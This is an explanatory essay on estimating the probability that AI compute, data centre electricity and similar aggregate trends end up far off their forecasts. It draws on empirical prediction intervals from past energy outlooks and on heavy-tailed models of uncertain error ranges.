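# Forecasting extreme deviations in AI compute and other aggregate trends

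## Trends, deviations and growth regimes

People who plan for AI rely on forecasts of a few large totals, such as the computing power of the chips companies buy, the electricity data centres use and the number of research papers published each year. Most of these forecasts extend a trend line and put a range around it. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, defends this as the right baseline, which means examining how a quantity has grown, investigating the causes and assuming the growth continues. An extreme deviation is an outcome far outside the range, usually one that differs from the trend line by a factor of several or more.

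If a series has grown threefold a year, the probability that it ends up ten times above or below its trend depends a lot on how far ahead the forecast looks. Over one year, the series would have to grow by a factor of 30 instead of 3 to end up ten times above trend, or shrink by 70% to end up ten times below. Over four years, it would have to grow by a factor of 5.3 or 1.7 a year. Over ten years, the factors are only 3.8 and 2.4, and few people would call annual growth by a factor of 2.4 a shock. Published ranges are often little help in estimating the probability. Epoch AI, for example, projects how many AI models will exceed given amounts of training compute by 2030, and gives a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario beside its median. Scenarios like these have no probability by themselves, so a reader cannot tell how often the true value should fall outside them.

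Each of these totals is an aggregate series, a yearly or quarterly sum over many actors. The series for AI compute is new compute, the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The series for energy is the electricity consumption of the world's data centres. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. The series for research output is the yearly count of science and engineering articles, which was 3.5 million worldwide in 2024, according to a US National Science Board figure that the university association AAU reports.

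### Measuring a miss

A series that multiplies by the same factor every year, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, follows an exponential trend. This trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters often count growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth of 2.5 times a year is 0.40 OOM a year, and growth of 3 times a year is 0.48. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2026 for 2030 has a horizon of four years, over which growth of 3 times a year adds 1.9 OOM.

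If the forecast for year four is 81 and the outcome is 810, the forecast misses by 729. If the outcome is 8.1, it misses by only 73, although it is wrong by a factor of ten in both cases. The log error, which is the logarithm of the actual value divided by the forecast, has the same size in both cases, +1 OOM in the first and −1 OOM in the second.

The standard deviation measures the typical size of such errors. Past log errors of +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3 have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, a factor of two either way. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the centre and 95% within two. With a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, a miss of tenfold or more in either direction is at least 3.3 standard deviations out and happens about once in 1,150 forecasts. With a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, it happens about once in 22.

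A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme outcomes much more probability than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.3 OOM, a tenfold miss comes about once in 1,150 forecasts under a normal distribution, but about once in 100 under a common heavy-tailed one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

Such a tail is easy to overlook when calibrating only on ordinary periods. In *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) took quarterly US economic growth from 1947 to early 2015 and removed the highest and lowest 5% of quarters. Standard tests did not reject a normal distribution for the remaining quarters, but they rejected it at the 1% level when the extreme quarters were included.

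Before looking at the details of a case, a forecaster needs a starting probability, or prior, which often comes from counting past cases. For example, if two of 40 earlier four-year forecasts of fast-growing technologies missed by a factor of ten, the 40 forecasts are the reference class and the base rate of such misses is 5%. A forecaster who starts with a 5% probability that a similar forecast for AI chips will miss by that much is using the base rate as a prior.

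Counting deviations from a trend requires deciding what the trend was. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, uses the record for crossing the Atlantic as an example. Later data on ships suggest that steamships improved linearly, and at that pace they would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. At the time, though, the ship record could have looked exponential, and a forecaster who extrapolated it that way would have missed by much less. A base rate of forecast errors should use the trend that people could have drawn at the time, which may not be the one that fits best now.

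### Noise, jumps and trend breaks

When a total falls well below its trend line, a forecaster has to decide whether to revise the forecast for later years. If the shortfall is noise, meaning scatter around an unchanged trend, the forecast can stay the same. For example, a large chip shipment that slips by three weeks can lower one quarter's total and raise the next.

A jump moves the level once without changing the growth rate. Korzekwa gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which was over a century of progress at the old pace. This only about doubled the record, a log error of less than 0.3 OOM. A jump equal to many years of progress can therefore be a modest multiple of the previous level. In a series that already triples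 every year, a doubling equals less than eight months of growth.

In a trend break, the growth rate itself changes, and the gap then widens for as long as the new rate lasts. Take a forecast of threefold growth for a series that in fact doubles each year:

| Year | Forecast | Actual | Actual as share of forecast | Log error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% | −0.18 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% | −0.35 |
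| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% | −0.53 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20% | −0.70 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 9% | −1.06 |

If a series doubles each year when it was forecast to triple, after four years it is at 16/81 of the forecast level, about a fifth, and after six years the forecast is more than ten times too high. No single year looks dramatic, and the press would report a boom because the series is still doubling. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM, the first year's shortfall is hardly more than one standard deviation, so a sensible forecaster might well leave the forecast unchanged.

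A growth regime is a period in which one set of causes keeps the growth pattern roughly stable, and a trend break is the change from one regime to another. New compute has been through such a break. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. A forecast that extended the 2023 pace for two years would have been nearly six times too high.

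Economists have debated for decades how much of a long-run forecast error comes from rare breaks and how much from the accumulation of ordinary shocks. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) examined the view that US economic series have a "unit root", meaning that every shock permanently shifts their level. He showed that a single unmodelled break can keep standard tests from rejecting a unit root, even if the effects of all other shocks fade. He rejected the unit root for 11 of 14 long-run series after allowing for a fall in level in 1929, and for post-war output after allowing for a change in slope in 1973. He interpreted those two events as the only shocks with persistent effects.

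Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the dates of the two breaks as given. The objection matters more in forecasting, because a forecaster can't look at a chart and pick 1973 as a historian can, and has to assign a probability to a break whose date, direction and size are all unknown.

Some apparent breaks in a trend are artifacts of how the data are counted. Early in 2026, the blog post *Looks Like it is Happening* reported that searches of arXiv, the server where physicists post papers, found 1,192 theoretical high-energy physics papers for December 2025, up from 780 a year before. For the first half of February, the count rose from 333 to 581. Fowlie simulated how a surge like this can appear even when the submission rate is constant. He assumed 250 submissions a month, a revised version of each paper about six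 months later, and a search that lists each paper under its latest date. The newest month then contains both new papers and revisions of old ones, roughly 500 in all, while the original submissions from earlier months are now listed under later dates, so the count appears to double.

A quantity can rise substantially without departing from its trend. The economics blogger paulgp found that the number of machine-learning papers grew 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026. There were many more papers by the end, but the growth rate had not changed.

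### Why totals go far off trend

Totals should be steadier than their parts because good years at some companies offset bad years at others. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) gives the standard calculation. If N firms of equal size have independent shocks, the total's volatility is one firm's volatility divided by √N. With a million firms and 12% volatility per firm, the total would move by 0.012% a year, whereas real economies move by around 1%.

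His own explanation is that firms differ greatly in size. The volatility of the total is then one firm's volatility multiplied by h, the square root of the sum of the squared market shares, and a few very large firms keep h large. AI compute is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at about a quarter. If the other four split the remaining 46% evenly, h is about 0.34. The total is then about a third as volatile as a single owner's stock, as it would be if nine equal companies owned everything.

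That is enough for a bad year but far too little for a tenfold miss. If Google's share vanished, the total would fall by a quarter, or 0.12 OOM. If all five vanished, 29% would remain, which is still within a factor of four of the forecast. Google would need 37 times its expected compute to raise the total tenfold while everyone else stayed on trend. A total can miss by that much only if most of its parts move together.

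*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers financial firms whose AI agents run on the same underlying model. It writes actor k's loss as aₖJ + ξₖ, where J is a shock common to all actors, aₖ is the actor's exposure to it, and ξₖ is a random term specific to that actor. As the number of actors grows, the average of the ξₖ terms approaches their mean, but the common shock still adds J times the average exposure to the average loss.

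Even weak correlation between the parts of an aggregate can keep the total volatile. *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks* (Foerster, Sarte and Watson, 2008) splits US industrial production into 117 sectors. From 1984 to 2007, the average correlation between two sectors' growth rates was 0.11. If the 117 sectors were equal and independent, the total would have 9% of a typical sector's volatility. With a correlation of 0.11 it would have 34%, and adding more sectors would hardly lower that. In the actual data for 1972–2007, the standard deviation of quarterly growth was 5.8 percentage points at an annual rate. Setting all co-movement between sectors to zero lowers it to 1.9. Differences in sector size mattered little, which counts against Gabaix's explanation at the level of sectors. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) also reduces the estimated role of single firms. When shocks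 overlap in time and partly cancel, the two main channels from firms to the total account for between 1.5% and 12% of observed volatility, compared with between a tenth and a third in the static calculation.

Sectors can also move together because a shock in one spreads to others. A fire at one supplier, for example, can disrupt every firm that buys from it. When Foerster and colleagues accounted for sectors buying from one another, shocks that started in single sectors explained about half of the variation after 1984. The worst years show signs of this spreading. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 459 manufacturing industries and found that in 1973 and 2008, the two years when output fell by two standard deviations, 11% and 14% of industries, respectively, had two-standard-deviation falls of their own, compared with an average of 3% in other years.

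AI projects share both financing and supply risks. According to the IEA, data centre investment has grown too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets and now depends on capital markets, so a change in investor sentiment would affect every builder at once. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, should last at least through the end of 2027, and developers are also queuing for grid connections and gas turbines.

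A common cause can affect some trends much more than others. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) traces the very different tail risks of more than a hundred economic variables to the same few underlying shocks. Something similar may be happening in publishing. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose 20% at the largest journals and 81% at those that had received fewer than 15 a quarter. AI writing tools are an obvious candidate for a shared cause, but part of the 81% rise is probably a rebound, because journals selected for having few submissions in one year tend to receive more the next.

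Averaging many forecasts that extend the same trend is not much better than relying on one, because they tend to be wrong together. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

### What the tails change for planners

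For power grids, a much smaller factor counts as extreme. The IEA's projection for data centre electricity use implies growth of about 14% a year, so an error of a factor of two puts the forecast about five years early or late. New compute grows by that factor in nine months. If electricity use in 2030 were ten times the projection, data centres would consume nearly a third of the world's electricity. Planners can neglect that possibility, but not an outcome of double or half the projection, because a very large data centre takes about two years to build and the grid around it usually takes longer. Building too little delays projects, and building for demand that never comes may leave other customers paying for the unused capacity.

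Uncertain growth rates make it hard for regulators to predict when models will cross compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the compute of a typical model is a tenth of such a threshold, it will reach the threshold in 3.3 years at twofold annual growth, 2.1 years at threefold and 1.4 years at fivefold. An agency that plans its hiring around threefold growth could face its full caseload before it has enough staff if growth is faster.

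People disagree most about how much weight the tails deserve when planning safety preparation. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. Being unprepared for fast progress could mean deploying dangerous systems without safeguards, while much early preparation, such as the capacity to evaluate models, stays useful if progress is slow. On the other side, money spent on remote scenarios is not available for present problems, and people can justify almost any precaution by appealing to catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues advise planning for a range of futures and spending less effort debating precise probabilities. This helps in deciding which contingencies deserve a plan, but less in deciding how much to spend on each, which is hard to do without rough probabilities. Suppose a programme is worth funding only if the chance of compute ending up at least tenfold above trend exceeds 2%. Under a normal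 distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, the chance is about 1 in 2,300, and the programme is a waste of money. With a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, the chance is about 1 in 44, just enough to justify the programme.

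## Error ranges taken from past forecasts

A forecaster can try to measure whether forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.5 OOM. If an organisation has published a forecast every year for thirty years, the forecaster can compare those forecasts with the outcomes to see how far they missed. An empirical prediction interval is a range based on these past errors rather than on a model's assumptions.

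Williams and Goodman proposed the method in 1971. As Gardner (1988) describes it, they fitted a model to the first part of a series, made a set of forecasts, recorded the errors, added one observation, refitted the model, and repeated the process until the data ran out. The distribution of errors at each horizon is then placed around a new forecast with the same horizon to give its error range. Gardner knew of no application since 1971 and attributed this to the tedium of the procedure. Computers have removed that obstacle, and anyone with an archive of published forecasts can skip the refitting.

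The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has such an archive in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, which goes back to 1982. Comparing the natural gas price that each old edition projected for ten years ahead with the actual price gives a set of log errors, which can be used to compute a range for a new ten-year forecast. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) uses 23 such errors, with a standard deviation of 0.34 OOM, a factor of 2.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a new forecast of $5 has a 95% range from about $1.05 to $24, and a tenfold miss happens about once in 270 forecasts. For total electricity sales, the standard deviation ten years ahead is only 8%, so a forecast of 4,000 terawatt-hours has a range from about 3,460 to 4,740, and a tenfold miss is virtually impossible.

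The errors have to come from real forecasts, because a model nearly always fits the data it was built on better than it predicts new data. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* compares fitting errors with forecasting errors for 1,001 series from a forecasting contest. About the expected number of observations fell outside the models' theoretical ranges during fitting, but far more did during forecasting.

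### What the method assumes

Lee and Scholtes proved in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (2013) that, with enough data, ranges built from past forecast errors contain the right share of outcomes even if the forecasting model is wrong. If a model is always 10% too high, its past errors centre on 10%, which shifts the range back to where it should be. A crude model has large past errors, which widen the range. In one simulation, every forecast was too high by one standard deviation of the noise. The model's theoretical 80% range contained 59% of the next outcomes, while the range from past errors contained 79%.

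The proof requires the series to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. AI compute keeps growing, so it is not stationary, but its growth rates or forecast errors might be. In practice, today's forecasts have to go wrong in the same ways as past forecasts, and about as often.

The method also needs a long record. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead, which takes 30 years for a quarterly series and 120 years for a yearly one. Even with 120 observations and normally distributed noise, their 80% ranges for ten steps ahead contained only 73% to 79% of outcomes when they fitted a normal distribution to the errors. The ranges also ignore current conditions, so they are as wide after a calm year as after a chaotic one.

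### A test on 18 energy forecasts

The *Annual Energy Outlook* falls well short of these requirements, so it is a useful test of whether the method works when they aren't met. Kaack and colleagues took 18 quantities from it, including the prices, production and consumption of oil, gas and coal, electricity sales, and the energy use of homes, businesses and transport. They used 1985–2002 as the training range and tested the results on the 2003 to 2014 editions, excluding 2009 because EIA updated its main projection that year but not its scenarios.

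They compared four ways of putting a distribution around the official projection. The table lists them with the number of quantities for which each one did best:

| Distribution around the official projection | Best for |
|---|---|
| Normal, centred on the projection, with the standard deviation of past forecast errors | 9 of 18 |
| The past errors themselves, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 of 18 |
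| Normal, centred on the projection, with the standard deviation of past changes in the quantity itself | 3 of 18 |
| The past errors themselves, with any bias left in | 2 of 18 |

They measured success with the continuous ranked probability score. For every possible value, a forecast distribution gives a probability that the outcome will be no higher than that value. Once the outcome is known, the correct probability is 0 for all values below the outcome and 1 for all others. The score squares the difference between the forecast and correct probabilities at each value and adds up the squares, so lower is better. For a single-number forecast, the score equals the absolute error.

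Suppose the outcome is 30% above the projection. The projection alone scores 30. Three equally likely scenarios at −10%, 0 and +10% score 25.6, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% scores 19.9. If the projection is exactly right, the scores are 0, 2.2 and 4.7. A wide range therefore gets a better (lower) score when the projection is far off and a worse one when it is exact.

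EIA attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so Kaack and colleagues gave equal weight to the main projection, the highest scenario and the lowest. The normal distribution with the standard deviation of past errors beat this by a statistically significant margin for all 18 quantities. The scenarios were far too narrow, with an average of only 13.7% of actual values falling between the lowest and the highest. Under a more generous reading, the farthest scenario is just one standard deviation from the projection, but the best method for each quantity still did significantly better, except for petroleum consumption.

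The ranking among the four methods is much less certain. There were only 11 test forecasts at the shortest horizons and five at nine years, and the significance tests treated them as independent. For natural gas consumption, the best method beat the runner-up by 0.2%, and adding the 2015 data reversed their order.

The score is also a poor guide to extreme deviations. Suppose one forecast gives a tenfold overshoot a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%. If the overshoot doesn't happen, the squared differences at the tenfold mark are 0.0001 and 0.000001. If it does, they are 0.98 and 0.998. The two forecasts score almost the same either way, although one gives the overshoot ten times the probability. Nine wins for the normal distribution are good evidence that it describes ordinary errors, but not that its tails are right. Kaack and colleagues warn that it may understate extreme events.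 It does at least allow for errors larger than any on record, unlike a distribution made only of past errors.

### Past bias did not predict future bias

Kaack and colleagues corrected each projection for the median past error, lowering the new forecast if the old ones had mostly been too high. This improved the forecasts of coal production and residential energy use but usually made the others worse, because the direction of the errors had changed. Projections of coal prices, for example, were too high for a long period and then too low.

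Some very simple forecasts were also more accurate than the official projections. Persistence, the forecast that a quantity will stay at its latest value, did better for 10 of the 18 quantities. This was partly luck, since several trends flattened in those years and electricity sales hardly grew. Extending a straight line through the last seven years of data did significantly better than the official projection for eight quantities, but Kaack and colleagues chose seven years because that worked best in the test period, which a forecaster in 2003 could not have known.

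*Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026) found a similar reversal in EIA's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, which looks up to two years ahead. Forecasts of US crude oil production a year ahead were 8.7% too high on average until July 2008 and 3.1% too low after that. The two biases largely cancel over 2004 to 2024, so a forecaster who looked only at the overall average would see almost no bias.

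Agovic also scored the same four methods on 17 short-term forecasts. Using past errors with their bias left in came first or tied for first on 16 of them. The comparison probably favours this method, because the ranges were built from errors in the same period they were scored on, August 2004 to December 2023, and this method copies those errors most closely. The result therefore may not contradict Kaack and colleagues, who found that leaving the bias in was rarely a good idea. Agovic also found that the normal distributions understated the chance of upward price spikes. This is easier to accept, since a symmetric distribution can't reproduce a record in which the large surprises were mostly upward.

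### The largest errors came late

A change in the size of the errors is a bigger problem for tail estimates than a change in their direction. A rough check for this uses the dates of the largest percentage rise and the largest percentage fall between 1949 and 2014 in each of 17 US series, which cover much the same energy quantities plus GDP and inflation. Of these 34 changes, 9 came in 2005–2014 and only 7 in the preceding thirty years. Eight of the nine were falls, most of them probably due to the financial crisis. The other 18 came before 1975, so the calm period in between may have been the unusual one.

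The errors in the *Annual Energy Outlook* show a stronger pattern. An error counts as extreme here if it lies outside the middle 95% of all errors for the same quantity in the same band of horizons (1–5, 6–10 or 11–21 years). For natural gas production up to five years ahead, this means a projection more than 12% too high or more than 20% too low. About 5% of errors are extreme by definition, but for 15 of the 17 quantities they were more frequent in 2005–2014 than in 1995–2004. For ten quantities, including total energy use, electricity sales, coal consumption and GDP, every extreme over-projection since 1985 fell in 2005–2014. A forecaster who computed an error range for any of these ten in 2004 would have had none of those over-projections in the data.

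Some clustering is to be expected. Nearly half of all the projections that can be checked against outcomes are for years in that last decade, and the quantities move together, because a recession lowers the use of gas, coal and electricity at once. Simulations can show how much this explains. They give every projection the same 2.5% chance of being an extreme over-projection and the same 2.5% chance of being an extreme under-projection, whatever the decade, and they scatter the 34 extreme yearly changes at random over 1950–2014. The table shows how often chance alone produces clustering at least as strong as in the real data:

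| Correlation between quantities | Extreme errors more frequent than in the decade before, for 15 of 17 quantities | All extreme over-projections in 2005–2014, for 10 quantities | 9 of 34 extreme yearly changes in 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| 90% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| 99% | 30.5% | 0.4% | 27.5% |

Given the correlations in the historical data, the probability of nine extreme yearly changes in one decade is 27%, so they could easily be a coincidence. The probability is still below 5% for the rise in extreme errors for 15 quantities, and below 0.5% for the concentration of over-projections for ten quantities.

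These simulations leave out correlation over time. If one edition's projection for 2010 is too high, its projection for 2011 and the next edition's projections will probably be too high as well. Allowing for this could raise the probability for the 15 quantities above 5%. For the ten quantities with late over-projections, correlations over time would have to be 99% or more to raise it that far, and the typical value is about 75%. So the errors probably did become larger, and a range based on the earlier record would have been too narrow for several of the most important quantities.

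### Energy outlooks since 2014

More recent outcomes show that errors can also keep the same direction for many years. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the main projections in successive editions overestimated total energy use and, from the 2010s on, underestimated wind and solar generation. Coal declined faster than projected. Natural gas production grew so quickly that in some years it exceeded even the high oil and gas supply scenario, but the supply scenarios for oil generally bracketed the actual outcomes.

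EIA attributes part of this to how it designs the projections. The main case assumes that current laws won't change and that tax credits will expire on schedule, but lawmakers extended the wind and solar credits several times. A forecaster who expects another extension has a good reason to raise the projection. Correcting for a specific cause like this is better than correcting by the average of past errors, because the forecaster can drop the correction when the cause no longer applies.

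The forecasting process has changed too. EIA published no *Annual Energy Outlook* in 2024 because it was updating its model, according to *AEO 2025 highlights the importance of federal-level electricity policies for reducing CO2*, a summary of the next edition by the consultancy Synapse Energy. *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) has 11 scenarios, and its foreword describes it as a tool for analysing alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". Errors from the 1990s therefore come from an older version of the model as well as a different energy system.

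Kaack and colleagues had recommended that EIA publish the standard deviation of its past errors. The new retrospective no longer centres on tables of percentage errors, but it comes with a data file covering most scenarios since 2005, so outsiders can calculate the standard deviations themselves.

### Thirty forecasts contain few tail events

Even if the errors were stationary, thirty yearly forecasts would be too few to estimate tails well. Ten-year forecasts made in 2000 and 2001 share nine of their ten years, so a shock in 2008 throws off both. Across successive editions, 47% of the projections for US coal consumption in 2012 were extreme over-projections. These count as many errors, but they resulted largely from failing to foresee that cheap shale gas would displace coal in power stations.

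Overlap between the forecast periods greatly weakens the evidence from a record with no large misses. Suppose none of 23 ten-year forecasts missed by a factor of ten. If the 23 were independent, the true probability of such a miss could be as high as 12% per forecast, and a run without one would still occur at least one time in twenty. But a record of thirty-odd years contains only three decades that don't overlap. With three independent forecasts, the probability could be as high as 63% by the same calculation. Pooling 18 quantities helps, but by much less than a factor of 18, because the same recessions and the same drilling boom affected most of them.

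The figure of one tenfold miss in 270 forecasts for the gas price therefore comes mostly from assuming a normal distribution. The data are used to estimate the standard deviation, and the formula then gives the probability of errors larger than any observed. Kaack and colleagues could not reject a normal distribution for most quantities, but with about thirty errors, statistical tests often fail to detect a departure from it. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues had already modelled the same publication's errors in 1994 because extreme ones were so common.

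Kaack and colleagues tried two ways of giving more weight to the most relevant errors when conditions change. One favoured the most similar past situations, and the other divided the record at apparent breaks. Neither helped consistently, and the researchers suspect that such methods need more data. The choice of years can matter a great deal. In one analysis of a liquefied natural gas export terminal, whether the planner took the errors of 2005–2014 into account made the difference between a profit and a loss.

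### Why use it anyway

The best argument for the method is that the usual alternative, published scenarios, is a poor guide to uncertainty. The scenarios tested by Kaack and colleagues contained only about one outcome in seven. Kaack and colleagues concede that their results may not carry over to the future, since both the energy system and the forecasting process can change. But their test period was mostly the decade in which the errors changed, and ranges from the earlier record still beat the scenarios for every quantity. Large errors favour any method that gives wide ranges, so the margin might be smaller in calmer times.

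People can also check and adjust error ranges based on past errors. Someone who expects the next decade to be twice as volatile as the last can double the standard deviation and explain why. They can't do this with a scenario range that has no stated probability, because it doesn't imply a standard deviation.

Few old forecasts of AI compute have reached their target dates, and the same is true to a lesser extent of data centre electricity. Of the four methods, only the one that uses past changes in the quantity works without an archive of past forecasts. Kaack and colleagues recommend it when the forecasting record is short, and it ranked first or second for 11 of their 18 quantities. But it can only reflect growth regimes that have already occurred in the series, so a forecaster should treat the result as a minimum width for the range and use other evidence to estimate the probability of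 a miss by a factor of ten.

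## Why extreme outcomes are likelier than stated ranges imply

A new data series has no past forecasts to check, but other fields have long records of stated ranges and later outcomes. In 1961, physicists put the electron's mass at 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 the accepted value was 0.510999, 3.3 standard errors higher. If the stated error had been right and errors were normally distributed, a miss this large would happen about once in 1,000 measurements.

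Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 old measurements from particle and nuclear physics with much more precise later ones. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were more than two standard errors off, whereas a normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were more than four standard errors off, roughly 700 times the predicted share. Remeasured soil samples from a former uranium plant in Ohio showed a similar pattern. A forecaster can use records like these to estimate how far to trust a range that has no track record of its own.

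### When the standard deviation is itself uncertain

A stated standard deviation is an estimate. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the stated one. The stated value is then right on average, but misses of more than five stated standard deviations happen about once in 2,300 forecasts, compared with once in 1.7 million if the stated value is always right. Misses of more than one stated standard deviation become slightly rarer, falling from 32% to 28% of forecasts, so someone who checks only ordinary errors would see nothing wrong.

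Shlyakhter and Kammen (1993), in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, work this out for a continuous spread of possible standard deviations. They measure each miss as x, the outcome minus the forecast, divided by the stated standard deviation. They define t as the true standard deviation divided by the stated one, so t = 3 means that the stated range was three times too narrow. For a given t, outcomes are normally distributed, with probability density falling as exp(−x²/2t²). They assume that the probability density of large t falls as exp(−t²/2u²), where u describes how unreliable the stated standard deviations are. If u is 0, the stated standard deviations are always right.

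The overall probability of a distant x is the sum of its probabilities under each value of t, weighted by how likely that t is. Small values of t contribute almost nothing because they make the outcome nearly impossible, and very large values contribute little because they are rare. Most of the sum comes from a narrow peak in between, so the height of that peak approximates the sum well. This is called the saddle-point method. Multiplying the probability of x given t by the probability of t gives the exponent −x²/2t² − t²/2u², which is highest where t² = u|x|. Both terms are then −|x|/2u, so the tail falls like exp(−|x|/u) instead of exp(−x²/2).

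For example, if u is 1 and an outcome lies nine stated standard deviations from the forecast, the peak is at t = 3, so the most likely explanation is that the range was three times too narrow and the outcome was three true standard deviations out. Each has a factor of exp(−4.5), and their product is exp(−9), or about 1 in 8,000. The corresponding factor for a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation is exp(−40.5), less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

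The long tail comes from variation in t. If every range were too narrow by the same factor of three, the errors would still follow a normal distribution, but a wider one. Shlyakhter found that a widened normal distribution fitted the physics data very poorly.

The exact version of the model also sets the probability that t is below 1 to zero, so it can widen a stated range but never narrow it. This is reasonable for fields with a record of overconfidence, but the model is unsuitable for a forecaster whose past ranges have contained too many of the outcomes.

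The size of the correction depends on the assumptions about t. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, start from a two-case example like the one above, then treat the size of the error as uncertain, then the size of that uncertainty, and so on. If the error is the same size at every level, the variance grows without limit as levels are added. If it starts at 20% and each level's error is 90% of the one before, the variance levels off at 23% above its original value. Where to stop adding levels is therefore a judgement, as they acknowledge.

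*The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* (2025) concludes that the future is structurally more extreme than the past. Its mathematics supports a narrower claim, that a forecaster who is unsure of the standard deviation should use a distribution with heavier tails than the estimate alone would give. The mathematics does not show whether the world itself is becoming more volatile.

### Estimates from physics, population and energy

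To estimate u, Shlyakhter and Kammen calculate x for each old forecast or measurement, plot how often it exceeds each value, and find the curve that fits best. They get a u of about 1 for physical constants and about 3 for population projections and US energy projections. For u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, a shortcut gives the probability of a miss of at least x in either direction:

probability ≈ exp(−|x| / (0.7u + 0.6))

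Suppose a forecast is 100 and its stated standard deviation is 10. An outcome above 150 or below 50 is more than five standard deviations from the forecast, and the normal distribution gives this a probability of about 6 in 10 million. The shortcut gives exp(−5/1.3), or 2%, for u = 1 and exp(−5/2.7), or 16%, for u = 3. The full calculation gives 1.8% and 15%, so the shortcut is quite accurate here.

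The table also shows Shlyakhter and Kammen's inflation factors, by which a forecaster would multiply the distance from the forecast to each end of a stated 95% range to make it a real 95% range:

| u | Chance of a miss beyond x = 5 | Chance of a miss beyond x = 10 | Inflation factor for a 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 0.00006% | practically zero | 1 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.05% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% | 3.0 |
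| 3 | 16% | 2.5% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 23% | 5% | 5.2 |

A United Nations projection put France's 2005 population at 58.9 million, with a range of about 58 to 59.7 million. Applying the factor for u = 3 widens that range to 55.2 to 62.1 million. Such ranges had already proved too narrow for France, whose 1985 population fell more than five stated standard deviations below a projection made in 1972.

The energy estimate comes from the *Annual Energy Outlook*. In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) compared the Outlook's projections for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors with what happened. The normal distribution underestimated how often extreme outcomes occurred. Triangular distributions, which some analysts draw between a low and a high scenario, did even worse because they assign zero probability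 to anything outside that range.

Shlyakhter's *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994) gives more detail on the energy data, for which the best fit was u = 3.4. Projections for 1990 made in 1987 had somewhat smaller errors than those made in 1983, but also narrower ranges, so large values of x were about equally common. Relative to their stated ranges, broad totals were no more predictable than single sectors.

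If a field has no record of its own, Shlyakhter borrows u from another field. For example, one projection put sea-level rise by 2050 at 33 cm. He calculates that the chance of a rise above 150 cm is about 5 in a million under a normal distribution, but 1.8% with u = 1, a lower bound borrowed from physics. The normal estimate is very sensitive to the standard deviation, which was about 26 cm in the version he and Kammen fitted. With the original projection's 32 cm, it rises about 25-fold, to about 1 in 8,000, while the estimate for u = 1 rises only to about 3%. The longer tail makes the result depend much less on the standard deviation, which nobody knows well.

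### The worst errors are missing from the fit

Shlyakhter and Kammen started with population projections for 164 countries and dropped 31 because of extreme errors, with x as high as 300. They attribute these errors to unexpected migration, often by war refugees, unreliable censuses, and politically motivated reporting. The estimate of u = 3 comes from the remaining 133 countries, all with x below 10.

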